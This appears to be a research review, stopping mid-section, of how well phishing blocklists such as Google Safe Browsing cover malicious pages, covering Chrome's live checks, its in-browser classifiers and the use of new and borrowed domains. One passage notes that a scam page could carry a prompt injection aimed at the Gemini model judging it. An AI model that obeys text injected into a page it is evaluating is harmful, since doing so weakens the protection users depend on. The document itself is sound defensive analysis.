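That conclusion doesn't follow, because the crawler visited every half hour and could record at most one change per visit, so a page had to stay up for about 50 hours to show 100 changes. A quarter of the pages with one change lasted no more than 0.48 hours, compared with 2.42 hours for pages with five changes and 4.83 hours for pages with ten. Each extra change adds 29 minutes, almost exactly the time between visits. Changing a page's appearance may help attackers, but these figures would be much the same if it had no effect.

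### What the clock and the downloaded list miss

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that victims may visit a page before its address reaches the feed. They call this period minimal and cite *Sunrise to Sunset* in support, but in that study it averaged almost nine hours, longer than the median lifespan in *7 Days Later*. Many of the pages had probably done much of their damage before their addresses reached the feed and timing began.

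The length of this gap depends partly on how easily people can report phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) lists forwarded emails among the organisation's main sources, but warns that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing messages because they treat the reports as harmful. A change in a mail provider's filters could therefore delay an address's entry into the feed or keep it out altogether. Google might then look faster when timed from entry into the feed, even though users had waited longer for protection.

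A downloaded list also omits protection that exists only in the browser. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate warning for pages that Google suspects with less confidence. Google claims that Enhanced Protection, which is optional, makes users ten times safer, according to *Google says Chrome's Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer* (Li, 2026). Chrome introduced the new warning after Lee and colleagues had finished their study, but their method would probably miss it anyway. Their 18.41% figure describes only the stored blocklist, so Chrome users may have had more protection.

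The researchers may also have matched addresses to lists incorrectly. They checked seven other blocklists, and Google's did far better than any of them. OpenPhish came second with just under 6% of the addresses, and PhishTank had none. In *PhishLang*, PhishTank already had 15% of plain phishing pages before the researchers reported them. Zero matches out of 286,237 looks more like a fault in the comparison, or in the copy of the list, than a true measure of PhishTank's coverage.

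The same fault could have affected the result for Google. A single entry on Google's list can cover many related addresses, so searching only for complete addresses will miss some protected pages. The paper doesn't describe the matching in enough detail to rule this out.

Lee and colleagues suggest that Google missed so many addresses because it isn't an APWG member and has no access to the feed. That is hard to reconcile with *PhishTime*, in which Google listed 98% of the plain and lightly cloaked pages that the researchers reported only to the APWG. Google may have lost access since then, or may have received those reports through another organisation.

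### Why other studies found higher coverage

Saha Roy, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams* that Google listed about 80% of ordinary phishing pages. They mainly studied scams involving non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital collectibles that people buy with cryptocurrency. They collected 439 NFT phishing addresses from Twitter promotions and, for comparison, randomly sampled 439 ordinary phishing addresses from Certstream, a live stream of newly issued website security certificates. They then checked four blocklists every ten minutes for a week.

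According to the paper's text, Google listed 79.9% of the ordinary pages, with a median delay of 84 minutes. The figures in the table are 84.13% and 49 minutes, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Even on the less favourable figures, Google had listed about 40% of the ordinary pages after 84 minutes, compared with about 9% after 5.8 hours in *7 Days Later*.

Short lifespans cannot explain why coverage was 18% in *7 Days Later* and 80% for the ordinary pages in the NFT study. Those ordinary pages lasted longer, but 78% of them went offline within a week, and the median removal time was nine hours. Lee and colleagues also counted late listings, so a page that went offline quickly could still count as listed.

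Starting the clock at the feed makes a difference. According to the table in the NFT study, the APWG's feed listed only 51% of the ordinary phishing pages, after a median of 3 hours 15 minutes. Google listed more of them, and faster. If Saha Roy and colleagues had started their clock when a page reached the APWG feed, they would have missed nearly half of the pages, and Google would have listed many of the others before the clock started.

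Google's coverage also varied with the type of scam. It listed about 80% of the ordinary pages but only 18.8% of the NFT scams (23.27% according to the table), although the researchers used the same method for both. Saha Roy and colleagues point out that the NFT pages asked visitors to connect a cryptocurrency wallet and had no fields for passwords or card numbers. The pages also imitated projects that a detector might not recognise as brands. Most of the NFT pages were still online three weeks later, so Google had plenty of time to find them.

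#### Tests in the browser

Tests that open phishing pages in real browsers can include protection that a downloaded list misses. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) did this with 250 phishing addresses in November 2025. Chrome blocked 41%, Edge 65%, and Firefox and Opera 74% each. None of them blocked any of the test's 250 harmless addresses. At least three vendors supported the work, and the report does not indicate how old the phishing pages were.

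Chrome's score had fallen from 70% in January to 63% in April, 50% in August and 41% in November. Google's blocklist probably wasn't getting worse, because Firefox, which also relies mainly on that list, scored between 70% and 76% in all four tests. With 250 addresses, chance could account for a gap of several percentage points, but not for the 33-point gap between the two browsers in November.

The consumer group Which? had found an even larger gap in 2022. Chrome on Windows blocked 28% of 800 newly discovered phishing sites, a figure also reported in The Star's *Research* (2022), while Firefox blocked 85%. Google replied that browsers using the same detection technology were very unlikely to differ so much, and that it remained sceptical of the findings. The objection is reasonable, but AV-Comparatives later found a gap in the same direction. Until someone explains the gap, neither test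 reliably measures Google's blocklist, though both are evidence of how the browsers performed during testing.

A 2026 test by Norn Labs, which offers its own anti-phishing browser extension, produced a figure very close to the one in *7 Days Later*. The company collected about 250 addresses from public threat feeds, confirmed by hand that they were phishing, and found that Google had missed 84%. In the discussion thread *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*, jdup7 (2026), who worked on the test, explained that the company checked whether Google flagged each page at the time of the scan. jdup7 expected Google to catch almost no pages at launch and more over time. The 84% therefore includes pages that Google may have listed an hour later.

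#### Comparing the estimates

The estimates below are for ordinary or plain phishing pages where the study separated them from other kinds.

| Study | Source of the addresses | When the researchers checked | Google's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhishTime* | Planted pages, mostly reported to six organisations | For a week | 93% |
| Saha Roy and colleagues | New security certificates | For a week | 80–84% |
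| *PhishLang* | New security certificates | Soon after discovery | 51% |
| AV-Comparatives, November 2025 | Not stated | During an 11-day test | 41% in Chrome, 74% in Firefox |
| Lee and colleagues | APWG feed | Over five months | 18% |
| Norn Labs | Public threat feeds | When it scanned the page | 16% |

The figures vary partly because some studies waited longer than others for a listing. *PhishLang* and the NFT study both drew on new certificates, but the *PhishLang* figure comes from a single early check. After reports and a wait of up to a week, that figure also reached 84%. A short wait may also explain the low figure from Norn Labs, but it cannot explain the 18% that Lee and colleagues found, because they collected Google's list for months.

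The source of the addresses probably matters more. A new certificate reveals a website directly, often soon after its owner sets it up, but is less useful for finding pages on free hosting services, because many of them use one certificate for all their customers. About 45% of the domains that Lee and colleagues examined belonged to hosted sites, so their sample contains many pages that a search of new certificates would tend to miss. A feed also contains whatever link somebody reported, which may be a redirect that Google never listed even if it listed the page it leads to.

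Lee and colleagues also counted every address separately, although there were about three addresses for each domain. Missing one operation that uses thousands of addresses therefore lowers Google's coverage much more than missing a single page on a hacked website. A sample with fewer addresses per operation could produce a much higher figure for the same blocklist.

None of the studies in the table weights pages by their number of victims. Which? warned that its test did not distinguish between a widely shared phishing site and one that only the testers had visited. This could matter a great deal, since a small share of attacks drew most of the visits in *Sunrise to Sunset*. A blocklist with 18% coverage might protect most potential victims or very few, depending on how early it caught the busiest pages. Lee and colleagues had no records of visitors, so they could not determine which is closer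 to the truth.

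## Chrome's move to real-time checks and in-browser detection

Google has tried to shorten the unprotected period in two ways. Since 2024, Chrome has checked most unfamiliar addresses with Google's server at the time of the visit, so a new listing takes effect almost immediately. Chrome also examines pages itself to try to catch some that are not yet on any list.

### From a stored list to a live check

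Until March 2024, Chrome's default mode, Standard Protection, relied on a list stored on the device that could be up to an hour out of date. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) says the list had also become too big for some devices, and that others could not always receive updates on time. A list on Google's server does not have these limits, so it may include pages missing from the downloaded copy that Lee and colleagues searched.

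Sending Google every address a person visits would reveal their browsing history, so the live check has several steps to prevent that:

1. Chrome looks for the address in two stores on the device. One lists sites that are probably harmless, and the other holds recent answers from the server.
2. If neither settles the matter, Chrome converts the address into a 32-byte hash. It also hashes shortened forms of the address, such as the domain alone, so that one listing can cover a whole site.
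3. Chrome cuts each hash down to its first four bytes, encrypts these and sends them to a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company.
4. The relay removes the user's IP address and other identifying details, then forwards the request to Google among those of many other users.
5. Google's server decrypts the four-byte fragments and returns the full hash of every unsafe address that starts with one of them.
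6. Chrome compares these with the full hashes from step 2 and shows a warning if any match.

A four-byte fragment has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible web addresses, so it does not identify a page. Google sees the fragments but not who sent them. Fastly knows who sent each request but cannot read it, so the arrangement protects users' privacy only if the two companies do not combine their data.

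Chrome still falls back on the stored list for a while if live checks keep failing, or if a company's network blocks the relay. Under Google's specification, addresses on the probably-harmless list also get only the stored-list check, so if an attacker breaks into one of those sites, visitors still face the old delay. In 2024 Google was working on letting a page load while the check was running, which is faster but means a page could appear before its warning.

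### What Google expected to gain

Li and Bawa (2024) wrote in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* that Google made the change because the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so many sites were gone before the stored list was next updated. They expected live checks to block 25% more phishing attempts than Chrome did before. For example, if Chrome had been stopping 60 of every 100 attempts, it would now stop 75.

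Google does not appear to have published a result since. The 2025 AV-Comparatives tests offer a rough outside comparison, because Chrome by then had live checks and Firefox still used a stored list. Chrome did no better than Firefox in any of the four tests. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the gap between the two browsers is still unexplained.

The benefit of a live check depends on how long pages last. Suppose Google lists a page the moment it goes live, and visits are spread evenly over the page's life. For a page that lasts 10 minutes, a stored list would block about 17% of visits if refreshed every 30 minutes and about 8% if refreshed every hour, while a live check would block every visit. For a page that lasts five and a half hours, the stored list would block between 91% and 95% of visits, depending on the refresh interval, so a live check would add very little.

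Google's forecast of a 25% increase falls between these cases. It means that the stored list was already blocking four-fifths of the attempts that a live check would block. On the same assumption about visits, this would happen if pages kept attracting visitors for 75 to 150 minutes after Google listed them. So most of the phishing attempts that Chrome can block probably involve pages that last much longer than 10 minutes. The very short-lived sites either attract few visitors or disappear before Google finds them, in which case a live check doesn't help.

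A live check removes only the distribution delay. In the invented timeline in the first section, it would have cut the total delay from 10 hours 40 minutes to 10 hours for the user whose stored list updated at 18:40.

Enhanced Protection had live checks years before Standard Protection did. In a May 2020 experiment for *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, researchers put up 70 phishing pages and opened them with live checks switched on. Only one reached the blocklist. The paper counts this against Google's claim that live checks improved detection of new phishing sites by 30%. But the server can only return what is already on its list, and the researchers had not reported the pages to Google.

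### Ten minutes or several hours

Google's figure of less than 10 minutes seems to conflict with *7 Days Later*, which found a median lifespan of 5.46 hours. Google has not said which sites it counted or how it timed them, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

Part of the problem is the word "average". Li and Bawa write that the average malicious site lasts less than 10 minutes, while Google's technical post of the same day says that most unsafe sites do. The second claim is about the median and is much easier to believe, because if one site in a thousand stayed up for a week, that site alone would push the mean above 10 minutes.

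Different starting points cannot explain the gap, because if Lee and colleagues had timed pages from launch instead of from the feed, their median would have been longer and even further from Google's.

The choice of pages could explain much more. A page has to last long enough for somebody to notice it, report it and get its address into the feed. Suppose that 900 malicious pages last five minutes, 100 last six hours, and an address takes an hour to reach the feed. The median lifespan is five minutes, but a study that follows live pages from the feed would include only the 100 that last six hours, each with five hours left. Google counts malware and unwanted software as well as phishing, and it may count every throwaway address as a separate site.

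If this is right, the two figures mostly describe different pages. The 10-minute figure is then a poor guide to how long a typical reported phishing page stays dangerous, and the 5.46-hour figure leaves out pages that disappear before anyone reports them.

### Chrome's own phishing classifiers

When Google has not yet found a page, Chrome needs a way to judge the page itself. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* is a three-year study of how Chrome does this, based mainly on reading and running the code of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

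The researchers found that Chrome downloads two classifiers from Google. One scores the page based on its address, structure and wording. The other, which Google added during the study, compares the page's appearance with known phishing targets. If either score passes its threshold, Chrome sends Google the address and details about the page. Google's server then classifies the page separately, and if it confirms the phishing, Google adds the address to the shared blocklist. The paper is unclear about whether Chrome warns the first visitor immediately or waits for the server.

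The content classifier missed most phishing. In May 2020, the researchers opened 300 confirmed phishing pages from PhishTank. Chrome never classified 34% of them, and it recognised 14% of the rest, or about 9% of the whole sample. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives a detection rate of 4% for May 2020 and 14% for the newest model, tested in April 2023. In either case, the classifier missed at least 86% of the phishing pages it examined. These figures exclude the visual classifier, so the two together may have detected more by 2023.

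Most of the failures to classify a page seem to have been ordinary software faults, which Google can presumably fix. The model failed to load in 37% of these cases, the part that computes the score failed to load in 7%, and problems with capturing or reloading the page accounted for 22%. But the researchers also confirmed that an attacker could build a page that Chrome would not classify at all, and even a perfect classifier would not prevent this.

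A classifier inside a browser is weaker than one on a server because it can use only information available on the device, its model has to be simple, and Chrome gives it half a second to gather its inputs. It also has to work for every kind of phishing. The researchers reviewed 25 academic papers on phishing and judged most of the defences they proposed unsuitable for these conditions.

False alarms are probably another reason, since phishing must be much rarer in everyday browsing than among the candidate pages that Google's server checks. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so their results don't show how much more phishing Chrome could catch without raising too many of them.

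### Whether browser reports reach the blocklist

A classifier that catches only some phishing pages could still be valuable if each detection protected all other users. To test this, the researchers put 735 harmless phishing pages online in two large experiments and monitored each page for a week.

In May 2020, Google listed 310 of the 315 pages that researchers reported directly, but only one of the 175 that they left for Chrome to detect. The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2021, and it was still there in July.

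By April 2023 the system had clearly improved. The researchers reported none of the pages this time, so a page could be blocklisted only if Chrome detected it or Google found it independently.

| Type of page | Chrome mode | Pages listed within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login page, suspicious address | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login page, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
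| Cloaked login page, random address | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, suspicious address | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first | Standard | 0 of 35 |
| No login form at first | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

Google listed about half of the plain login pages. Enhanced Protection did slightly better than Standard, but with only 35 pages in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Phones did as well as desktops, which suggests that Google had closed the coverage gap that *PhishTime* found in 2019.

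The listings were still slow. No pages were listed in the first half hour, and only 10% of the plain login pages were on the list after an hour. The median delay for pages that did get listed was 110 minutes, by which time roughly a quarter of all the plain pages were on the list. That is about as slow as waiting for a person to report the page and for Google to check it, though it doesn't require a person to notice the page.

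More surprisingly, Google listed only four of the 70 cloaked pages, even though Chrome's classifier runs in the visitor's own browser and so examines the real phishing page, whatever the attacker shows to security scanners. The most likely explanation is that Google's server visits each reported page to check it, receives harmless content and doesn't list the page, though the researchers could not observe the server. The experiment counted entries on the shared list, so Chrome may have warned some visitors about pages that were never listed.

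The classifiers missed every page that had no login form at first, such as those that ask visitors to scan a QR code. The researchers suspect that the classifiers depend too heavily on login forms. Google can still find such pages in other ways, as the *PhishLang* results showed.

The experiment may understate how well browser detection works against large attacks, because those would produce many automatic reports. It also predates the 2024 live check, which should bring new listings to users sooner but would not change how many pages Google lists.

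### Language models in Chrome

In May 2025, Google gave Chrome a much more capable way to judge pages by adding Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the user's computer. Bawa and colleagues argued that a model on the device could examine a page when the user loaded it, in the form the user saw. They repeated the claim that the average malicious site lasts less than 10 minutes, which Google had used a year earlier to justify live checks. That figure also suggests that live checks are not enough, because a site that disappears so quickly may never be crawled.

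Chrome ran the model only on pages with signs of a tech support scam, in which a fake virus alert frightens people into paying or handing over control of their computer. Chrome could send the model's findings to Google for a verdict only if the user had Enhanced Protection turned on. Other users benefited if Google later added the page to the blocklist. Bawa and colleagues acknowledged that a scam page might contain a prompt injection aimed at the model judging it, a weakness that Chrome's older classifiers did not have. They were still looking for solutions.

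In October 2026, Google announced that it had moved this work from the device to a larger Gemini model on its servers. According to the announcement, reposted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, Google made the change because the smaller model ran only on supported devices and because it wanted to cover more kinds of scam, including fake antivirus warnings and fake browser updates. The new model assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing then combines this assessment with the domain's reputation and other evidence.

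The page text still comes from the user's browser, so this design should keep much of the earlier one's advantage against cloaking. But it gives up some privacy, because it sends Google the text of some pages, while the live check is designed to hide addresses from Google. Google says it sends the text only when a page shows strong signs of a scam, and that it does not keep the text.

Google says the on-device model "proved successful" against tech support scams but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or time saved. It also claims that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer, whereas in May 2025 *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) said "twice as safe". *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer figure is based on the average number of warnings that users of each mode see.

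Counting warnings is a poor way to measure safety. A browser that also warned people about harmless pages would have a higher count, and people who choose Enhanced Protection may browse differently from other users. Google also designed its new, milder warning for less certain cases so that it could show more warnings. Rijo points out that Google has not published the threshold for these warnings or how many it expects to show. If the comparison includes the milder warnings, some of the tenfold difference comes from Google's decision to accept weaker evidence.

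Even if the claim is accurate, it applies only to the minority of Chrome users who have Enhanced Protection switched on. Google's last published count, from 2025, was more than a billion such users, out of roughly three billion. The rest get live checks and the older classifiers, but Chrome does not use Gemini to check the pages they open.

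## Newly registered, short-lived and borrowed domains

Reputation-based protection depends on a domain's history, including how long it has existed, how many people visit it, and whether anyone has caught it hosting something malicious. Attackers can get around this by registering a new domain, which has no history to judge. They can also put a page on a domain that already has a good history, either by opening an account with a free website builder or by breaking into someone else's site.

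### How old malicious domains are when they first appear

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with dozens of security scanners. The study classified 89.3% as attacker-created and the rest as legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. The table shows how soon the attacker-created domains appeared on VirusTotal.

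| Time since registration | Share of attacker-created domains that had appeared |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% |
| 7 days | 29.9% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 403 days | 90% |

A domain entered the dataset only if at least five scanners flagged it as malicious. Researchers often use a threshold like this to keep out harmless domains, because a single scanner can easily be wrong. But the threshold also excludes malicious domains that few scanners recognised, and these are the most likely to get past a blocklist.

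The detection date in Mashood and Nabeel's study is only the date when VirusTotal first recorded the domain. Suppose an attacker registers a domain on 1 February and starts phishing on 3 February. Someone submits it to VirusTotal on 10 February, and the fifth scanner flags it on 20 February. The study would give the domain's age at detection as nine days, although the attack began two days after registration and five scanners agreed only after 19.

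The researchers conclude that attackers use most of these domains within weeks of creating them, but the median age of 60 days at submission doesn't clearly support this. Attackers may have used the older domains for weeks before anyone submitted them, or may have left them idle, and the data don't show which.

Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies cybercrime, reports that some criminals leave domains unused for months because blocklist scoring systems rate new domains as riskier. About 2.3 million domains registered in 2024 were first blocklisted between June and December 2025, when all were at least five months old. Some of them may have been in use, unnoticed, for much of that time.

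The 89.3% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the domains. They counted a domain as compromised if it was at least three years old or ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites, and as attacker-created otherwise. A hacked two-year-old bakery website would therefore count as attacker-created. In the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which covers only phishing, attackers had registered a lower share, 74% of the 3.1 million domains reported between May 2025 and April 2026.

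The same problem affects the times from registration to detection reported by Lim and colleagues (medians of 16.3 days for domains registered for phishing and 86 days for hacked sites). They counted a domain as registered for phishing if its name contained or imitated a brand name, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names, and they counted every other domain as hacked. An attacker's domain with an ordinary-looking name would therefore be counted as hacked. The "hacked" group probably contains many such domains, since it would be strange if half of all hacked websites were less than three months old when detected. The true median for hacked sites is probably much higher.

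For individual brands, Lim and colleagues found a median of 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. They classified 90% of the Postal Service domains as registered for phishing, but only 51% of the Microsoft ones, so the Microsoft figure includes many more domains that existed long before the attack. It doesn't show that fake Microsoft pages stayed up for over a year before anyone noticed.

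### Judging a new domain by its neighbours

Blocklist operators can sometimes judge a domain with no history by the domains registered alongside it. Attackers often buy domains in batches, so if several from a batch turn out to be malicious, an operator can list the others before anyone uses them. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study that started from a small set of known malicious domains and used registration patterns to find related ones. Of the domains it found, 73% later appeared on blocklists.

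Estimates of how many malicious domains belong to batches vary enormously with the definition:

- Mashood and Nabeel put 78% of attacker-created domains in batches, which they defined as five or more domains bought from the same registrar (a company that sells domains) on the same day.
- Interisle's *Press Room* (2026) reports that 11 million of the 24 million domains used in a year's attacks were bulk-registered, or 46%.
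- Lim and colleagues also required the names to be similar, and found that only 8% of phishing domains qualified.

The first definition is too loose to show that a single buyer registered a batch. According to Interisle's figures, the registrar Dynadot sold more than a million domains in 2025 that were later blocklisted, or about 2,800 a day. Any five of those sold on the same day would count as a batch, even if five unrelated criminals had bought them.

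Stricter methods still find many domains that the blocklists missed. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, grouped domains by creation time, registrar and name server. According to Interisle, they found about two unlisted domains in the same batches for every three on a blocklist.

Interisle did a similar check on domains ending in .loan, and people then reviewed the results. It started with 76,892 blocklisted domains and found another 31,777 that seemed to belong to the same buyers. Many were just numbers, registered in long sequences. Interisle attributes most of them to Funnull, a hosting operation for online scams that the US government placed under sanctions in May 2025.

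The FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains it had found on Funnull's infrastructure. Only 56.6% ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitors, which include the APWG's phishing feed and several commercial lists, but not Google Safe Browsing. Some of the missing domains may never have hosted an attack, in which case blocklist operators would have had little reason to add them.

Interisle also found that 10% of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top were on a blocklist by mid-May 2026. It projects that attackers account for 20% once later listings and unlisted neighbours are included. CircleID reports that ICANN researchers responded that such estimates depend heavily on definitions. Even if the 20% figure is right, software that blocked every new domain would mostly block harmless ones.

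Sharing a server with malicious domains is much weaker evidence against a domain than belonging to the same batch as them. Eight of the ten server addresses that hosted the most attacker-created domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data belonged to Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Two of these addresses each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. But Cloudflare also serves a huge number of legitimate sites, so a blocklist operator can't simply block these addresses.

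### How far other lists lag behind the APWG

A domain on one blocklist may still be missing from others. Lim and colleagues measured how much later each of six other lists added domains that had appeared in the APWG feed.

| List | Median lag | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| PhishStats | 2.3 days | 142 days |
| Malware-filter | 3.7 days | 256 days |
| OpenPhish | 4.1 days | 258 days |
| PhishTank | 4.4 days | 168 days |
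| Phishing.Database | 64 days | 389 days |
| Phishunt | 931 days | 676 days |

The longest lags are probably artifacts of the data collection. The researchers had collected the APWG feed since July 2021 but the other lists only since the end of May 2024. A domain that reached both the APWG and Phishunt in January 2022 could therefore appear to have reached Phishunt more than two years late. This would inflate all the means, as well as the medians for Phishunt and Phishing.Database.

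The medians of two to four days are more believable, because a lag that short is possible only if the APWG listed the domain around when the researchers were collecting the other lists. Even two days is a long lag, since the median phishing page in *7 Days Later* was offline within five and a half hours. A late listing can still be useful if the attacker puts new pages on the same domain, as many attackers did in *Sunrise to Sunset*.

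Lim and colleagues' comparison covers only domains that the APWG had already detected, so it can't establish their conclusion that the APWG consistently detects phishing domains before the other lists do. The other lists contained about 69,000 domains that were missing from the APWG feed, 9% of all the domains collected, even though the researchers had followed those lists for only five months. Software that consults several lists should therefore catch noticeably more phishing domains than software that relies on any one of them.

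### How long a domain survives after listing

A blocklist protects only the people whose software uses it, but if the registrar suspends a domain, every page on it becomes unreachable for everyone. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains took an average of 11.5 days after detection to disappear from the official records of active domains. Domains that imitated the spelling of a brand name took 23 days.

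Nosyk and colleagues found much shorter survival times. They took phishing domains from the APWG, PhishTank and OpenPhish between August 2023 and January 2024, and checked each one repeatedly for a month after it was listed. They reported 768 of the domains to the registrars that had sold them. The reported domains survived an average of 70 minutes after listing, and the others 61 minutes. The longest-lived domain in either group lasted about 18 hours.

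Reporting a domain therefore made no visible difference. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that registrars may already follow the same feeds, or that other people were reporting the same domains. Of the registrars notified, three typically suspended a domain within minutes, while the slowest took nearly four and a half hours. The experiment shows that one more report adds little when a domain is already in a major feed, but it doesn't show what would happen to a domain that nobody had listed.

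The averages of about an hour also leave out the worst cases. To avoid including hacked sites, the researchers kept only domains less than 90 days old when listed and suspended within the month. They therefore dropped any domain that stayed up all month, and they don't report how many of those belonged to attackers. The maximum of only 18 hours is also odd, since a month of checks should have caught at least a few suspensions after the first day.

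Interisle's study of .loan shows how many domains such a sample could miss. Of the 76,892 blocklisted domains there, only 7.2% disappeared from the official records within a year of registration. None of the unlisted neighbours had been suspended by September 2025. Interisle chose .loan because of its unusual growth, so this is an extreme case. But it suggests that the figures from Nosyk and colleagues show how fast prompt suspensions happen, and are little guide to how often registrars suspend malicious domains.

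Registrars can't suspend a domain every time someone complains. Namecheap received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 for itself and its sister company Spaceship, and confirmed phishing in 27% of them, according to the registrar's figures relayed in *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025* (Levy, 2026). Some of the other 73% may also have been correct, since a page may have gone offline or shown the reviewer something harmless.

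Quick suspension doesn't seem to drive attackers away from a registrar. Nosyk and colleagues found almost no relationship between how quickly registrars suspended malicious domains and how many malicious domains they sold. The relationship with price was much stronger. Nearly half of the malicious domains cost $2 or less, and each extra dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains. These are correlations, but a plausible explanation is that an attacker can recover $2 from a single victim in the first hour.

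Spamhaus listed 3.37 million malicious or suspicious domains between April and September 2026, 57% more than in the previous six months (*Domain Reputation Updates*, 2026).

### Pages on borrowed domains

Free website builders such as Weebly and Google Sites let anyone publish a page under the company's own domain, so a phishing page hosted there benefits from that domain's reputation. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* compared 4,656 phishing pages on these services with the same number on their own domains. The median domain age was 13.7 years for pages on the free services and 71 days for the others.

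Malicious pages hosted on free website builders are also harder to find. They share the website builder's security certificate, so they don't turn up in searches of newly issued certificates. Search engines don't help much either, because Google had indexed only about 4% of such pages in an earlier sample.

To measure the effect on blocklists, the researchers collected 31,405 free-hosted phishing pages from Twitter and Facebook between November 2022 and May 2023, and an equal number of self-hosted ones. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison is unusually direct. Each cell gives coverage, then the median time to listing or removal in hours and minutes.

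| Who listed or removed the page | Free-hosted pages | Self-hosted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 18.4%, 6:01 | 74.2%, 0:51 |
| APWG | 32.9%, 8:54 | 47.9%, 4:26 |
| OpenPhish | 11.7%, 13:20 | 30.5%, 2:21 |
| PhishTank | 4.1%, 7:11 | 17.4%, 2:30 |
| Hosting service (removal) | 29.4%, 9:43 | 77.5%, 3:47 |

On these figures, Google was blocking about 37% of the self-hosted pages after 51 minutes, but only 9% of the free-hosted pages after six hours. (The 18.4% matches Google's coverage in *7 Days Later*, but the two studies used different samples from different years, so this is probably a coincidence.)

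The 18.4% figure is doubtful, however. The paper also gives Google's coverage for each of the 17 website builders, and the average weighted by number of pages is 45%. It also reports that Google had blocked about 31% of the free-hosted pages within 24 hours, which is impossible if Google blocked only 18.4% in a week. The true figure could be anywhere from 18.4% to 45%, but even 45% is far below the 74% for self-hosted pages.

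The gap is more convincing because two features of the study should have narrowed it. The classifier that found the self-hosted pages made more mistakes than the one for free-hosted pages, so the self-hosted sample probably contained more harmless pages, which Google would have been right not to list. The free-hosted pages also tended to stay up longer, which gave blocklist operators more time to find them.

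Blocklist coverage varied widely between website builders. Google listed 60% of the phishing pages on Weebly, with a median delay of 30 minutes, but only 11% of those on WordPress. Even on its own service, Google Sites, it listed only 25% of the pages, after a median of nearly 14 hours. The builders' own removal rates also varied widely, with Weebly removing 59% of the pages reported to it and Google Sites 8%. Because a blocklist operator can't block all of Google Sites, it has to find each phishing page separately.

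#### How common borrowed domains are now

Roughly one phishing attack in ten appears to use a service of this kind. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 432,990 such attacks out of 4.25 million between May 2025 and April 2026. Its latest quarterly *Phishing Activity* report, for May to July 2026, gives 102,947 out of 1.45 million, or 7%. These counts cover all services that let customers put sites under a shared domain, a broader group than the 17 website builders.

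The share barely changed between the last two full years, but the number of attacks roughly doubled, from 202,585 to 432,990. An earlier edition from the Cybercrime Information Center gave 256,026 for the first of those years, which would make the increase 69%. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, attribute the recent growth to services other than Google's Blogspot, where phishing had fallen sharply the year before. They note that companies often automatically trust addresses on well-known hosting domains, and that some of these services now offer AI tools that can produce a near-perfect copy of a brand's website.

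The real share of free-hosted pages is probably higher, because these counts come from feeds, and free-hosted pages are less likely to reach them. If the APWG's coverage rates from 2022 and 2023 still held and applied to all the feeds, a reported share of 10% would correspond to a true share of about 14%, though this is only a rough correction. The studies of registered domains described above would miss most of these pages, because researchers either removed shared hosting domains from the data or counted each one only once.

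Hacked websites are the other source of borrowed reputation. The Cybercrime Information Center's figures imply that they made up 26% of phishing domains in the year to April 2026 and 19% in the following quarter. These shares may be too high, because Strutt and Piscitello treat a domain as hacked whenever they can't show that an attacker registered it.

A hacked site is also harder to take down than an attacker's own domain. If the registrar suspended the domain, the owner would lose the whole website and often their email too. Nosyk and colleagues explain that the hosting company or the site's operator has to remove the malicious page instead.

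## Malware: how long download sites and new files go unflagged

A phishing page does its damage when a visitor types something in, but malware usually has to reach the device as a file, so defenders can flag either the address or the file. If a blocklist misses the address, antivirus software may still stop the file. AVLab's *Analysis of system protection against active online malware* (2025) describes how security products do this. Some hold a download in the browser until a server has analysed it. Others check how common the file is and, if it is rare, let it run and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as contacting a server that controls malware.

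Malware is also easier to confirm automatically. The *topDNS Report* (2026), by the internet industry association eco with the testing company AV-TEST, counted 10.4 million malware addresses between February 2025 and January 2026 by downloading and scanning what each one served. For phishing, AV-TEST compares screenshots with pages its staff have already checked, and verified only 137,090 of 3.16 million suspected addresses, or about 4%. Many of the others were probably phishing too, since the comparison recognises only pages that look like earlier ones.

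### How quickly hosts remove malware

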